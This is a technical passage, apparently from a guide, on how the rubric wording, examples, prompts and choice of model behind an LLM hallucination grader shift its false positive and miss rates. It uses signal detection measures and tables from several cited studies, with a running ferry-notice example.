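Suppose a grader gives every claim a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags those above a cutoff. The scores of supported claims form a bell curve around 30, and those of unsupported claims form one around 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. The curves overlap, so a supported claim that paraphrases its source clumsily may score 50, higher than a plausible invention that scores 45. The table shows how moving the cutoff affects 980 supported and 20 unsupported claims. The last row shows a sharper grader, whose scores for unsupported claims average 70.

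| Grader | Cutoff | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 17 | 22 | 43% |
| Original | 45 | 19 | 65 | 22% |
| Original | 40 | 20 | 155 | 11% |
| Sharper | 50 | 20 | 22 | 47% |

Lowering the original grader's cutoff from 50 to 40 catches three more errors, for a total of 20, but adds 133 false positives. The sharper grader catches the same 20 errors without adding any false positives.

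Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, has a separate number for each property. If H is the share of unsupported claims flagged, FA is the false positive rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, the formulas in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) are

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here d′ is the distance between the two curves and measures discrimination. The criterion c gives the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a positive value means that the grader needs more evidence before it flags. The original grader has a d′ of 3 at every cutoff, while c falls from 0.5 to 0 to −0.5. The sharper grader has a d′ of 4. (Psychologists call d′ "sensitivity", which is confusing because it is not the share of errors caught.)

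The formula gives GPT-5.1 a d′ of about 1.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a d′ between 1.5 and 1.6 on the bibliography checks by Kim and colleagues described earlier. GPT-5.1 caught far more of the bad entries, but it was worse at telling them from good ones. In the citation tests by Leung and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar d′ values for judging support, about 2.0 and 2.2, although Gemini rejected far more of the supported claims. These values are rough because the formula assumes two bell curves of equal width.

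As *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out, a judge's accuracy can change because it gets better at telling cases apart or because it flags more readily. The accuracy score alone may not show which happened. If 80% of the claims in a test set are unsupported, moving the original grader's cutoff from 50 to 40 raises its accuracy from 87% to 95%. If only 2% are unsupported, the same move lowers accuracy from 97% to 84%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) notes that a model that looks for unsafe buildings can likewise become more accurate by flagging more readily when a test set contains many unsafe buildings, even if it gets worse at telling them from safe ones.

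To find out whether a revision has changed the grader's threshold or its ability to tell supported claims from unsupported ones, a team can ask the grader for a confidence level with each verdict. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) treats each level as a separate cutoff, which gives a curve of sensitivity against false positive rate instead of a single point. If the revised grader's results fall on the old grader's curve, the revision has only moved the threshold.

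### A new rule after every miss

Suppose the grader in the ferry example misses the false figure of 317,000 passengers, and its developers add the rule "Flag any number that does not appear in the source." The grader now catches that error, but it will also flag an answer that correctly calculates fare income of €1.86 million in 2024, because the notice gives only the fare and the number of passengers. A test set made up of past misses contains only claims that should be flagged, so even a grader that flagged everything would get a perfect score, and the developers would not see the new false positives.

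False positives increase with the number of rules if breaking any one of them is enough for a flag. If each rule independently flags 0.5% of supported claims, ten rules together flag 4.9% and twenty flag 9.5%. Rules that overlap add fewer false positives. A well-aimed rule can also help the grader distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones, for example by making it compare every figure with the source and accept those that follow from it. But testing a rule on known errors doesn't show whether it is well aimed or crude. The criterion for fabricated evidence described earlier looked excellent until Farrow and colleagues tried it on real studies.

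More rules do not always catch more errors, either. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, compared two tools that build sets of automatic checks for a model's outputs. SPADE chooses the criteria by itself, while EvalGen, their own tool, lets a person edit them first. They tested both on 100 product descriptions, 49 of which they had judged to be bad:

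| | SPADE | EvalGen |
|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 9 | 4 |
| Bad descriptions caught | 49% | 73% |
| Good descriptions failed | 39% | 39% |

One of SPADE's checks searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", while EvalGen used a language model to judge whether the description was positive throughout. The two sets of checks differed in quality as well as number, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of adding checks.

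Whether a team notices this kind of drift probably depends on how it tests its grader. *RubricCraft* (2026) compares a rubric to a suite of software tests and measures both the bad work the rubric passes and the good work it fails. When Shankar and colleagues gave nine practitioners a table of results, eight mainly looked at the outputs that a check had failed, to see whether the check was right. This habit exposes false positives, so a team that reads its grader's flags is less likely to let the grader drift than one that only collects the grader's misses.

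### Prompts that tell the model to expect errors

A prompt can make a grader flag more without adding any rule. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested this on FINAL, their benchmark of errors in news summaries. They gave four models only summaries that contained errors, and compared an ordinary step-by-step prompt with one that also told the model that inconsistencies were present:

| Model | Precision, no hint | Precision, hint | Errors found, no hint | Errors found, hint |
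|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 70% | 51% | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72% | 64% | 54% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 65% | 58% | 54% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 75% | 67% | 67% |

For every 100 real errors, the hint led GPT-4o to find about 4 more and to make about 8 more false reports. Gemini made about 9 more false reports without finding any more errors. A lower threshold should also have caught more errors, so Gemini and Llama seem to have filled out their lists with discrepancies that weren't there. Claude's figures did not change, so the effect depends on the model.

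The hint was true for every summary in this comparison. In another version, a trained classifier chose which summaries to check, so the hint was sometimes false. Precision fell by 6 or 7 percentage points for the same three models and again stayed the same for Claude. Peisakhovsky and colleagues did not test the hint on error-free summaries alone, where every report would be a false positive. An instruction such as "Find the hallucinations in this answer" gives a similar hint, and most answers a deployed grader reads may contain no hallucinations.

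*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) comes closest to following a grader through a revision. Li had Gemini 3.1 Pro score about 1,500 chatbot answers and about 1,500 summaries, then score them again with a stricter prompt that told it to "reserve 4 for flawless work" and, "when torn, choose the lower". On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries' average score fell by 0.10 for accuracy and by 0.23 for overall quality. The chatbot answers' average score for correctness fell by 0.12. Only the verbosity score rose, by a small amount.

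The stricter prompt mostly kept the items in the same order. The old and new scores had a correlation of 0.89 for the accuracy of summaries and 0.88 for the correctness of answers, as expected if the main change was in the threshold. The order changed much more for vaguer qualities, with correlations of about 0.6 for complexity and verbosity. Both sets of scores come from the same model, so these correlations do not show whether the strict prompt brought it closer to human judgement.

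*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tests judge panels with three rubric wordings. The standard rubric asks for the better or correct answer. The strict one adds that any material error in facts or in following instructions should make an answer lose. The "evidence-first" one tells the judge to check factual support before choosing. Five models judged 619 pairs of answers under all three. Ba and colleagues use changes between conditions as a sign that a verdict is unreliable, but they do not report how often the strict or evidence-first wording changed a verdict. Their design also could not show a grader flagging more, because the judge had to pick one answer from each pair under every rubric.

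Changing a rubric's wording sometimes has little effect on a grader's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a small model to rewrite the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations so that they meant the opposite. The judge should then have reversed all its verdicts, but it reversed only 16.8% of them for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by LLaMA. The small model may have rewritten some criteria incorrectly, although the researchers checked a selection by hand. A team that adds a sentence to soften a strict rubric therefore can't assume that the grader will act on it.

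### A new model behind the same rubric

Replacing the grading model can change the flag rate more than any rewording. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students. Five larger models, all given the same prompts, then judged 200 responses from each coach. A response counted as a hallucination if it presented something invented or unsupported as fact, or added patient details that were not in the scenario.

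| Judge | Granite coach, flagged | Qwen coach, flagged | Flags that no other judge shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3 of 16 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.5% | 14.0% | 2 of 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.5% | 19.0% | 8 of 69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17.0% | 20.0% | 15 of 74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.5% | 39.0% | 39 of 121 |

A team that switched graders from Granite-4.2-30B to GPT-6.1 Sol would see the Qwen coach's measured hallucination rate rise from 4.5% to 39% on the same responses with the same rubric. The gap between the coaches would also widen, from 1 percentage point to 17.5.

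Nobody can say which judge was right, because no dental expert had graded the responses. GPT-6.1 Sol may have found hallucinations that the others missed, or it may have flagged too much. The flags that no other judge shared seem most likely to be false positives, but they explain only part of the difference. Without them, GPT-6.1 Sol would still have flagged 24.5% of the Qwen coach's responses, more than any other judge did. Flags that several judges shared could also be wrong, since models can make the same mistake.

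Replacing a grader's model can also make the grader more lenient. When Li swapped Gemini 3.1 Pro for Gemini 3.5 Flash and kept the original prompt, average scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on eight of the nine qualities measured and barely changed on the ninth, the correctness of answers. Changing models therefore leads to more flags only if the new model is stricter, whether by chance or because the team chose it for that reason. A team that compares candidate models only on known errors will tend to pick the strictest one.

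To detect such changes, Li proposes setting aside a fixed group of human-labeled items and having the current judge re-score them at regular intervals. Changes in the product cannot affect these items, so a shift in their scores means the judge has changed. With 200 items and one re-scored for every five new outputs, the method detected the swap to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 simulated runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 items and one re-scored for every twenty outputs, it detected the swap in only 4 of 60 runs on each. Detection typically took about 500 outputs or more.

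### Standards that change as people read

The people who write a rubric may also change their minds about what counts as an error. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" after watching nine practitioners build checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria partly by grading. Two graded some outputs before setting any criteria and still refined their criteria afterwards.

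Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. If failing one criterion fails the whole output, adding criteria can only increase the number of failures. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria, which could make them more lenient. Two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model failed to do this, they wanted to require it only of most names. Criteria drift can therefore make a grader either stricter or more lenient.

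Changing criteria also affect the reference labels. One practitioner twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier grades, despite not thinking it was bad. If a team tightens its definition halfway through labelling and does not revisit the early items, their labels will still reflect the looser definition. A grader that follows the new definition will then appear to raise false positives on those items.

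The study was small and its sessions lasted about an hour, so it cannot show whether criteria settle over weeks of use. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they do, because new outputs keep raising new questions. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), in which people assessed chatbot answers over successive rounds, also suggests that practice alone does not necessarily make evaluators more accurate. By the second round, they knew the criteria better and paid more attention to references, but they tended to give credit for the number of sources rather than for whether the sources were genuine or relevant.

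### Graders that approve too readily

Many graders start out too lenient, so it is right to make them stricter. The cardiology grader described earlier caught only about 39% of the errors in the first drafts, and the best small judges in *SLMJury* made most of their mistakes by accepting wrong solutions.

Under most prompts, the models in FINAL also missed more errors than they falsely reported. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suggest that the models reported only the errors they were confident about. With a plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 26% of the errors, and 78% of its reports were correct. With step-by-step reasoning, it found 67%, and precision fell to 66%. For every 100 real errors, it therefore found 41 more and made about 27 more false reports, which many teams would accept. On mostly correct text, though, the same change would catch fewer additional errors and probably produce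 more false reports.

The form of the question also affects how much a grader flags. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that models caught more of the faulty summaries, but raised more false alarms, when asked to list every error than when asked for a single verdict on whether the summary was consistent. Listing the errors and failing any summary with at least one gave the better F1 score. A team that starts asking its grader to list errors, perhaps only to get better explanations, should therefore expect more flags even if the rules stay the same.

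A lower threshold for flagging helps only if the grader can tell good outputs from bad ones. In the dental study, 35 of the Qwen coach's responses ran on until they hit the length limit, and nearly all of these had repeated, unrelated or invented text after the feedback. On a scale from 0 to 1, four of the judges scored these responses 0.37 to 0.55 lower for relevance than the coach's other responses. But Granite-4.2-30B gave them an average of 0.98, compared with 0.99 for the others. Making this lenient judge stricter would hardly have helped, because even failing every response below a perfect relevance score would have caught at most three of the 35.

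## What do examples in the rubric do to the error rates?

A rubric can include examples that people have already judged. A positive example contains something the grader should flag, and a negative example contains something that may look suspicious but should not be flagged. Language models can often learn a task from a few examples without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. In published tests, examples have sometimes made graders better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. They have also usually shifted the threshold for flagging a claim, up for some models and down for others.

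### Nine annotated summaries of the same article

The largest improvement comes from FaithJudge, a grader that Tamber and colleagues developed at the University of Waterloo and the company Vectara. They tested it on FaithBench, which has ten summaries of each article, all by different models. To grade one summary, FaithJudge uses the article, the other nine summaries, and human annotations of those nine. The annotations mark the faulty words, point to the relevant part of the article, and label each problem as unwanted, benign or questionable.

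With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%. The best method without examples reached 68.8%, using the same model and a standard prompt. Both figures cover only the summaries that people had labelled consistent or unwanted. The verdicts on all 750 summaries were:

| Worst problem, by human label | Flagged | Not flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 322 | 74 | 81% |
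| Questionable | 38 | 29 | 57% |
| Benign (true but not in the article) | 34 | 50 | 40% |
| None | 27 | 176 | 13% |

If the rubric allows true additions, the flags on benign summaries count as false positives and raise the false positive rate from 13% to 21%. If the rubric doesn't allow them, the 50 benign summaries that passed count as misses.

The annotated examples included the label "benign", but they did little to teach the judge what it means. In a separate run, Tamber and colleagues let the judge choose between consistent, benign and unwanted. It called 45 summaries benign, but human annotators had given only 10 of those that label. The annotators also found it hard to agree on which summaries were benign, so the examples may have been inconsistent.

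As Tamber and colleagues added examples, sensitivity rose and specificity fell slightly. The change was larger for some other judges. The table compares three models with and without examples. Its rates are approximations calculated from published accuracy and F1 scores, except for o3-mini with examples, whose rates come from the counts above:

| Judge | Unwanted caught, no examples | Unwanted caught, nine examples | Consistent flagged, no examples | Consistent flagged, nine examples |
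|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 44% | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 94% | 5% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 86% | 8% | 31% |

All three judges got better at telling the two groups apart. The discrimination measure d′ rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 for o3-mini, from 1.3 to 1.9 for GPT-4o, and from 1.2 to 1.6 for Llama. But all three also needed less evidence before they flagged. GPT-4o's false positive rate increased about sevenfold, even though its balanced accuracy rose from 65.9% to 79.5%.

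When most of the text is correct, adding examples might not make flags more reliable. If 2% of summaries had an unwanted hallucination and these error rates still applied, about 13% of o3-mini's flags would be correct without examples and 11% with them. For GPT-4o, that share would fall from 13% to 5%. FaithBench's summaries are unusually difficult, so false positive rates are probably lower on ordinary summaries, but the same trade-off could occur.

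Examples did not help every model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.8% with examples and 60.9% with its best prompt without them. Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of similar size, improved from 57.9% to 71.9%.

### Why same-article examples are a special case

FaithJudge's examples contain information about the article as well as the task. If a grader of the ferry answer also sees another answer in which a person has marked "317,000 passengers" as wrong, it can recognise the same error without comparing any numbers. Models often make similar mistakes on the same text, so some of the nine annotated summaries may contain the error the judge is looking for.

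The result therefore does not show that general examples would help a grader on a new document. A test of that would give the judge nine annotated summaries of other articles and compare the scores. Tamber and colleagues do not report this comparison. They extended the method to responses from RAGTruth, but the examples were again other models' responses based on the same source. With this method, balanced accuracy rose from 75.1% to 85.1% on descriptions of businesses, from 81.6% to 85.4% on question answering, and from 80.3% to 84.9% on summaries.

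The method suits a fixed test set, where people annotate a few answers per source once and the grader then checks every new model's answers about the same sources. Tamber and colleagues use it this way for a public leaderboard. A deployed grader usually has no annotated answers about the document it is checking against.

Examples taken from human annotations can also pass the annotators' mistakes on to the judge. Tamber and colleagues noticed some wrong labels in FaithBench. Because the examples and the reference labels came from the same annotation project, a judge that copied the annotators' habits would score well even where those habits were wrong.

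### Three examples from other articles

The FINAL benchmark gives a better idea of what general examples do. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested four models with and without three fixed examples, none of which concerned the summary under review. The last column is calculated from the other two, and arrows show the change when they added examples:

| Model | Real errors found | Precision | False reports per 100 real errors |
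|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% → 56% | 70% → 59% | 15 → 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% → 44% | 78% → 74% | 7 → 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49% → 39% | 46% → 66% | 58 → 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53% → 48% | 50% → 57% | 53 → 36 |

Adding the same three examples to the rubric made GPT-4o and Claude report more errors, both real and false, and made Gemini and Llama report fewer of both.

The models also became more alike in how many errors they reported. Without examples, Gemini reported about three times as many errors as Claude, but with examples each reported about 59 for every 100 real ones. One explanation is that the short lists of specific errors in the examples showed how much a grader should normally report, which the instructions left open.

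A grader could copy the choices made in the examples. In one example, a summary places a fire in east London, and the list of errors includes this location because the article mentions only Forest Gate. Forest Gate is in east London, so a grader that copied this example would treat even true details as errors if the article didn't state them.

Another example is a summary with no errors. It reports that a cat died in what an animal charity called a "senseless attack", though the charity's inspector had spoken of "two shocking and completely senseless attacks". This example can train a grader to accept a shortened quotation if it keeps the meaning.

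The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the examples. Peisakhovsky and colleagues wrote two versions of each kind of prompt and chose the better one for each model on a small development set, so the instructions may have changed along with the examples. They also tested only one set of examples. On average, models found 57% of the errors with step-by-step reasoning and no examples, compared with 47% with examples, at about the same precision.

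### Recalibration in a different grading task

*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when language models judged whether answers to human rights questions were aligned with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The judges received a detailed prompt, then the same prompt with four examples. These were one clear and one borderline case each of aligned and misaligned answers.

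In the table, a flag is a verdict of "misaligned". The borderline answers are ones that human experts had called partially aligned, and the judges had to put them in one class or the other:

| Judge | Misaligned answers caught | Aligned answers flagged | Borderline answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% → 88.3% | 11.2% → 9.5% | 62% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% → 81.2% | 8.6% → 6.4% | 55% → 53% |
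| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79.1% → 76.5% | 6.8% → 6.0% | 47% → 41% |
| Fanar | 25.7% → 45.2% | 0.9% → 2.7% | 9% → 24% |

Three judges flagged slightly fewer answers when the rubric included examples. Fanar, a Qatari model that had missed most misaligned answers, flagged considerably more. Raad and colleagues conclude that examples recalibrate thresholds and do not uniformly improve agreement with people. d′ barely changed for GPT-4o-mini or Grok, which supports this conclusion. Gemini improved a little, with 50 fewer false positives and only 8 more misses.

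The examples did not make the judges equally strict. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than twice as many borderline answers as Fanar, and the four judges' order of strictness stayed the same. Fanar's results are less certain because its safety filter blocked about a third of the answers. Making human rights judgements differs from checking claims against a source, but in both tasks the written rule leaves many cases open.

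### What has been tested separately

All these experiments compared whole sets of examples with no examples. A team writing a rubric also needs to know which kinds of example help, how many to include, and how to arrange them. Most of the evidence on those questions comes from other tasks:

| Property of the examples | Tests on graders of unsupported claims | Tests on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number | FaithJudge, with examples about the same source | Several grading tasks |
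| Only positive or only negative | None found | A judge of answers about videos |
| Ratio of positive to negative | None found | The same judge of answers about videos |
| Order | None found | Classification and medical questions |
| Closeness to the case graded | FaithJudge, without a comparison to examples from other sources | Sentiment, inference and causality |
| Matched pairs | None found | Sentiment and inference |

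Any advice on the ratio, order or pairing of examples for these graders is therefore an inference.

### The balance of positive and negative examples

A model may learn from its examples how often to give each verdict. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) traces this idea to *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), in which Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured whichever label was most common among its examples. They proposed correcting for this bias by adjusting the probability the model gives each label. Min and colleagues (2022) later found that the mix of labels affected the output more than whether the labels were correct.

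Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens to a model judge. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers. The researchers used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. Accepting an answer means not flagging it, so "accept" examples correspond to negative examples in a rubric for unsupported claims.

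| Accept and reject examples | Good answers rejected, NExT-QA | Bad answers accepted, NExT-QA | Good answers rejected, MSVD-QA | Bad answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 27% | 38% | 24% | 42% |
| 2 and 2 (first set) | 37% | 46% | 31% | 48% |
| 2 and 2 (second set) | 32% | 38% | 21% | 44% |
| 3 and 1 | 6% | 76% | 10% | 71% |

With three accept examples and one reject example, the judge rejected few good answers but accepted most of the bad ones. This suggests that if a team adds an accept example after every false positive, the false positive rate may drop because the grader passes nearly everything. A test set of only past false positives would not reveal this, just as a test set of only past misses would not reveal false positives caused by stricter rules.

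The judge with the opposite imbalance, three reject examples, rejected no more good answers than the judges with balanced sets. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers, so accept examples reinforced that tendency while reject examples had to overcome it. This explanation is doubtful because the judge with balanced examples accepted about as many answers as people did. Ahmad and colleagues could have tested it with the model's underlying scores, but they did not record them.

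The experiment had only one example set with each imbalance. The accept-heavy set also contained a different mix of question types, though Ahmad and colleagues argue that this could not explain such a large change. The judge was a small model that agreed poorly with people even when its examples were balanced. A stronger grader might be less affected, and a grader that tends to flag too much might respond differently to extra positive examples.

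Ahmad and colleagues also tested single examples. On NExT-QA, the judge accepted an average of 61.0% of answers after an accept example and 55.9% after a reject example. On MSVD-QA, the figures were 78.4% and 71.0%. Each average covers only two examples, and on NExT-QA one of the accept examples led to slightly fewer acceptances than one of the reject examples. The model that wrote the answers also received the example, so the answers may have changed too. The results are consistent with the idea that an example makes the judge more likely to give the same label, but the evidence is weak.

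### Number, order and choice

The first few examples often have most of the effect. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tested whether several model judges could replace a human annotator on five datasets, using zero to fifteen randomly chosen examples. In most cases the result changed little after three to five examples, though on one dataset two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen. FaithJudge's sensitivity also grew with the number of examples, but each new example provided more information about the same article.

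The choice of examples can matter more than whether a team uses any. With a single example, the acceptance rate on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% across the five examples Ahmad and colleagues drew. The most favourable draw raised the rate by 16 percentage points compared with no example, but the average increase over all five was about 6 points and could have been due to chance. With four examples, excluding the accept-heavy set, the range was only 54% to 58%. Ahmad and colleagues recommend averaging results over at least four draws. A team that sees an improvement with one set of examples cannot tell how much of it would remain with another.

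The order of the examples can also change the result. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues in which reordering the same examples changed accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. According to the literature review in *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), including more examples does not greatly reduce this variation. In *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions with images, the last examples influenced models the most, a pattern called recency bias. This bias could in principle make a grader more lenient if the rubric ends with a negative example, as FINAL's does, or stricter if it ends with a positive one. Raad and colleagues alternated the two classes to limit such effects, but did not test other orders.

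Similar examples can help more than random ones. *Retrieval Augmented Generation based Large Language Models for Causality Mining* (2025) describes systems that look for sentences stating a cause and effect. For each new sentence, the systems retrieved examples with similar meaning or a similar grammatical pattern. With GPT-4o, the retrieved examples worked better than random ones for every number of examples tested. A grader could retrieve past decisions about citations when it checks a citation, and past decisions about calculations when it checks a figure. But the grader might copy the verdict from the most similar case even when a small difference should change the answer.

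### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two nearly identical examples with different verdicts. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2023) built pairs from film reviews in *Comparable Demonstrations are Important in In-Context Learning*. They changed as few words as possible to turn a positive review into a negative one, such as replacing "like" with "hate".

When GPT-3.5 was given four ordinary reviews with their labels and asked to state the task, some of its answers were too narrow, such as judging reviews of comedies, and others were too vague, such as giving an overall evaluation. Matched pairs, which were meant to keep models from inferring the wrong task, produced better descriptions.

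Fan and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 classify new reviews. All the examples were film reviews, so reviews from Yelp and Amazon tested how well it coped with unfamiliar material. These are the accuracies with 12 examples:

| How they chose the examples | Films | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 95.6% | 91.0% | 85.4% |
| Most similar to the new review | 96.3% | 83.8% | 81.6% |
| Most similar, chosen separately for each label | 96.3% | 91.0% | 84.4% |
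| Matched pairs, at random | 95.4% | 94.4% | 90.8% |
| Matched pairs, most similar | 96.4% | 93.8% | 90.2% |

On film reviews, the method made almost no difference. On unfamiliar reviews, choosing the most similar examples reduced accuracy, but choosing them separately for each label removed most of the loss, so an uneven mix of labels probably caused part of it. Matched pairs gave even higher accuracy, so their advantage does not come only from having equal numbers of each label.

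Fan and colleagues also tested natural language inference, which is closer to grading unsupported claims. The model must judge whether a second statement follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Accuracy with randomly chosen pairs was between 1.2 percentage points lower and 3.5 points higher than with random single examples. Each accuracy is based on 500 cases, so these differences could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and newer ones may need less help identifying the task.

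A matched pair for the ferry notice could look like this:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry stopped for eleven weeks in spring 2024 so that the operator could fit electric motors. | Do not flag | The notice gives the same length, date and purpose in different words |
| The ferry stopped for eleven weeks in spring 2024 after the operator had fitted electric motors. | Flag | According to the notice, the operator fitted the motors during the halt |

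As the only example, the first claim could teach the grader to accept rewording, as intended. But it could also teach the grader to accept any claim whose dates and numbers match the source, which would let the second claim through. The second claim as the only example could teach the grader to flag "stopped" because the notice uses "halted", or to flag statements about motors.

When the grader has both examples, it can rule out these explanations, because the two claims get different verdicts even though they have the same subject, date and duration and both use "stopped" instead of "halted". They differ only in whether the new motors were the purpose of the halt or were already in place when it began. The pair therefore shows both a difference from the source that the grader should accept and one that it should not.

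A single pair of examples can still suggest a shortcut, such as flagging every claim that contains "after". A second pair can block that shortcut by including a claim with "after" that the grader should accept. For example, "The ferry resumed service after the operator had fitted electric motors" follows from the notice, while "The ferry resumed service before the operator had fitted electric motors" conflicts with it. No one has tested whether such pairs reduce false positives without adding misses in graders of unsupported claims, and a pair about the order of events may not help with citations or calculations.

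## How should a rubric be written and tested?

Suppose a team's whole rubric is "Flag any hallucinated or unsupported content." A grader with this rubric should catch the false figure of 317,000 passengers in the ferry answer. But the rubric does not define "unsupported", so the grader could also flag the paraphrase, the inference about fare income or the abbreviated citation without breaking any rule.

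Published prompts are often only a little longer. A judge prompt in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) defines a hallucinated answer as one with information that is incorrect, fabricated or not supported by the evidence, including "specifics absent from the source". It defines a supported answer as "fully consistent with the evidence". The diesel sentence meets both definitions because it is absent from the notice but doesn't conflict with it. The judge has to answer in one word, so nobody can see which definition it applied.

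Some false positives come from what the grader reads, so a team should check the grader's input before rewriting its rubric. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge flagged 15% of correct answers to questions from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, when it had the relevant background text. Without that text, it flagged 54% when it saw the question and the answer, and 20% when it saw only the answer, though the wording of those two prompts also differed. On RAGTruth, the judge produced 69% more false positives when given the source for a different item than when given no source.

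### Six additions to the rubric

The table turns the one-line rubric into a longer one. Each row adds a line, with a false positive that the line should prevent and an error that it might let through:

| Line added | False positive it targets | Miss it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a claim if the notice neither states nor implies it. Do not flag it if the notice states it in other words or if it follows directly from the notice. | "Fare income fell" | "The halt caused the fall in passengers", which is plausible but does not follow |
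| Allow background facts if they are true. | The diesel sentence | "Electric motors need no maintenance", if the grader believes it |
| Do not flag missing details, tone or citation format. Do flag a citation to the wrong document or page. | The citation "VF-AR24:12" | "VF-AR23:12", which points to the wrong year's report |
| Before each verdict, copy the claim and the nearest passage of the notice, or write "none". | "The answer wrongly claims that the engines broke down" | "The ferry ran in every week of 2024", if the grader quotes the annual total and stops there |
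| Answer "cannot tell" if part of the source is missing or unreadable. | A flag on fare income when the search missed the flat fare | The figure of 317,000, if the grader avoids a decision |
| For each citation, give separate verdicts on whether the document exists and whether it supports the claim. | A genuine report called "fabricated" because it supports only half of a claim | An unsupported claim, if the team acts only on the verdict about existence |

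Only the line about background facts has support from an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a prompt and keeps the rest the same. The other five follow published rubrics or respond to failures described earlier, but none of the studies discussed here measures their separate effects on both kinds of error.

### Writing both sides of a criterion

The rubric's first line defines what the grader should flag and what it should accept. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini et al., 2026) uses the same form to grade models that answer questions about audio clips, with a separate criterion for each question written as "Hallucinated if … Grounded if …".

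One example is a solo piano clip with a question about which violin technique the player uses. A criterion that accepts only answers that correct the false premise would fail the answer "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip", even though it invents nothing. Broadening the definition of "grounded" to include admissions of uncertainty fixes this, and the definition of "hallucinated" still covers invented violin details.

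Soi and colleagues found such problems by comparing the judge with people. A language model drafted the criteria, the judge applied them to responses that people had labelled, and the researchers revised the criteria after reading the disagreements. Over three versions of the criteria, agreement with the human labels rose from 86.4% to 89.3% and then to 90.1%. Over three versions of the judge's general instructions, agreement rose from 87.3% to 87.6% and then to 90.1%. Human annotators agreed with each other about 94% of the time. The figures do not show whether false positives fell, misses fell, or both.

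Adding criteria for each question improved agreement more than adding examples, web search or better general instructions. A team with a fixed test set can do the same, but a deployed grader constantly gets new questions and has to rely on a general rule.

The general rule also needs to limit which inferences count as supported. In *Play Favorites*, a study of whether model judges favour their own answers, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had human annotators count information as faithful if common sense made it easy to infer from the source. The prompt for the model judges did not mention inference, although the paper describes the two rubrics as the same. A judge could therefore mark down an inference that the annotators' rubric allowed. For the ferry notice, "follows directly" should cover arithmetic and conclusions drawn by combining sentences, but not likely causes.

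### Whether outside knowledge counts

Valjakka and colleagues tested this choice on their 900 labelled answers to general-knowledge questions. One prompt applied a faithfulness standard. The other told the judge that information missing from the short reference answer is not a hallucination unless it is contradicted or false. The table combines their results for three answering models, and arrows show the change from the first prompt to the second:

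| Judge | Good answers flagged | Bad answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% → 15% | 1% → 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% → 12% | 4% → 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% → 11% | 11% → 14% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43% → 5% | 27% → 65% |

The two prompts also differed in structure, so Valjakka and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to test a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a terse version of the other. Changing the standard improved agreement with people, but the structure made no detectable difference. An even longer prompt with more explicit decision steps did not consistently help either.

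In a further test, removing the extra details from answers and regrading them under the faithfulness prompt reduced the share of good answers flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%. True additions therefore caused many of the false positives, but not all.

The annotators labelled factual correctness, so the results do not show that every rubric should allow outside knowledge. A team that wants a summary of the ferry notice should instead write, "Flag background facts even if they are true."

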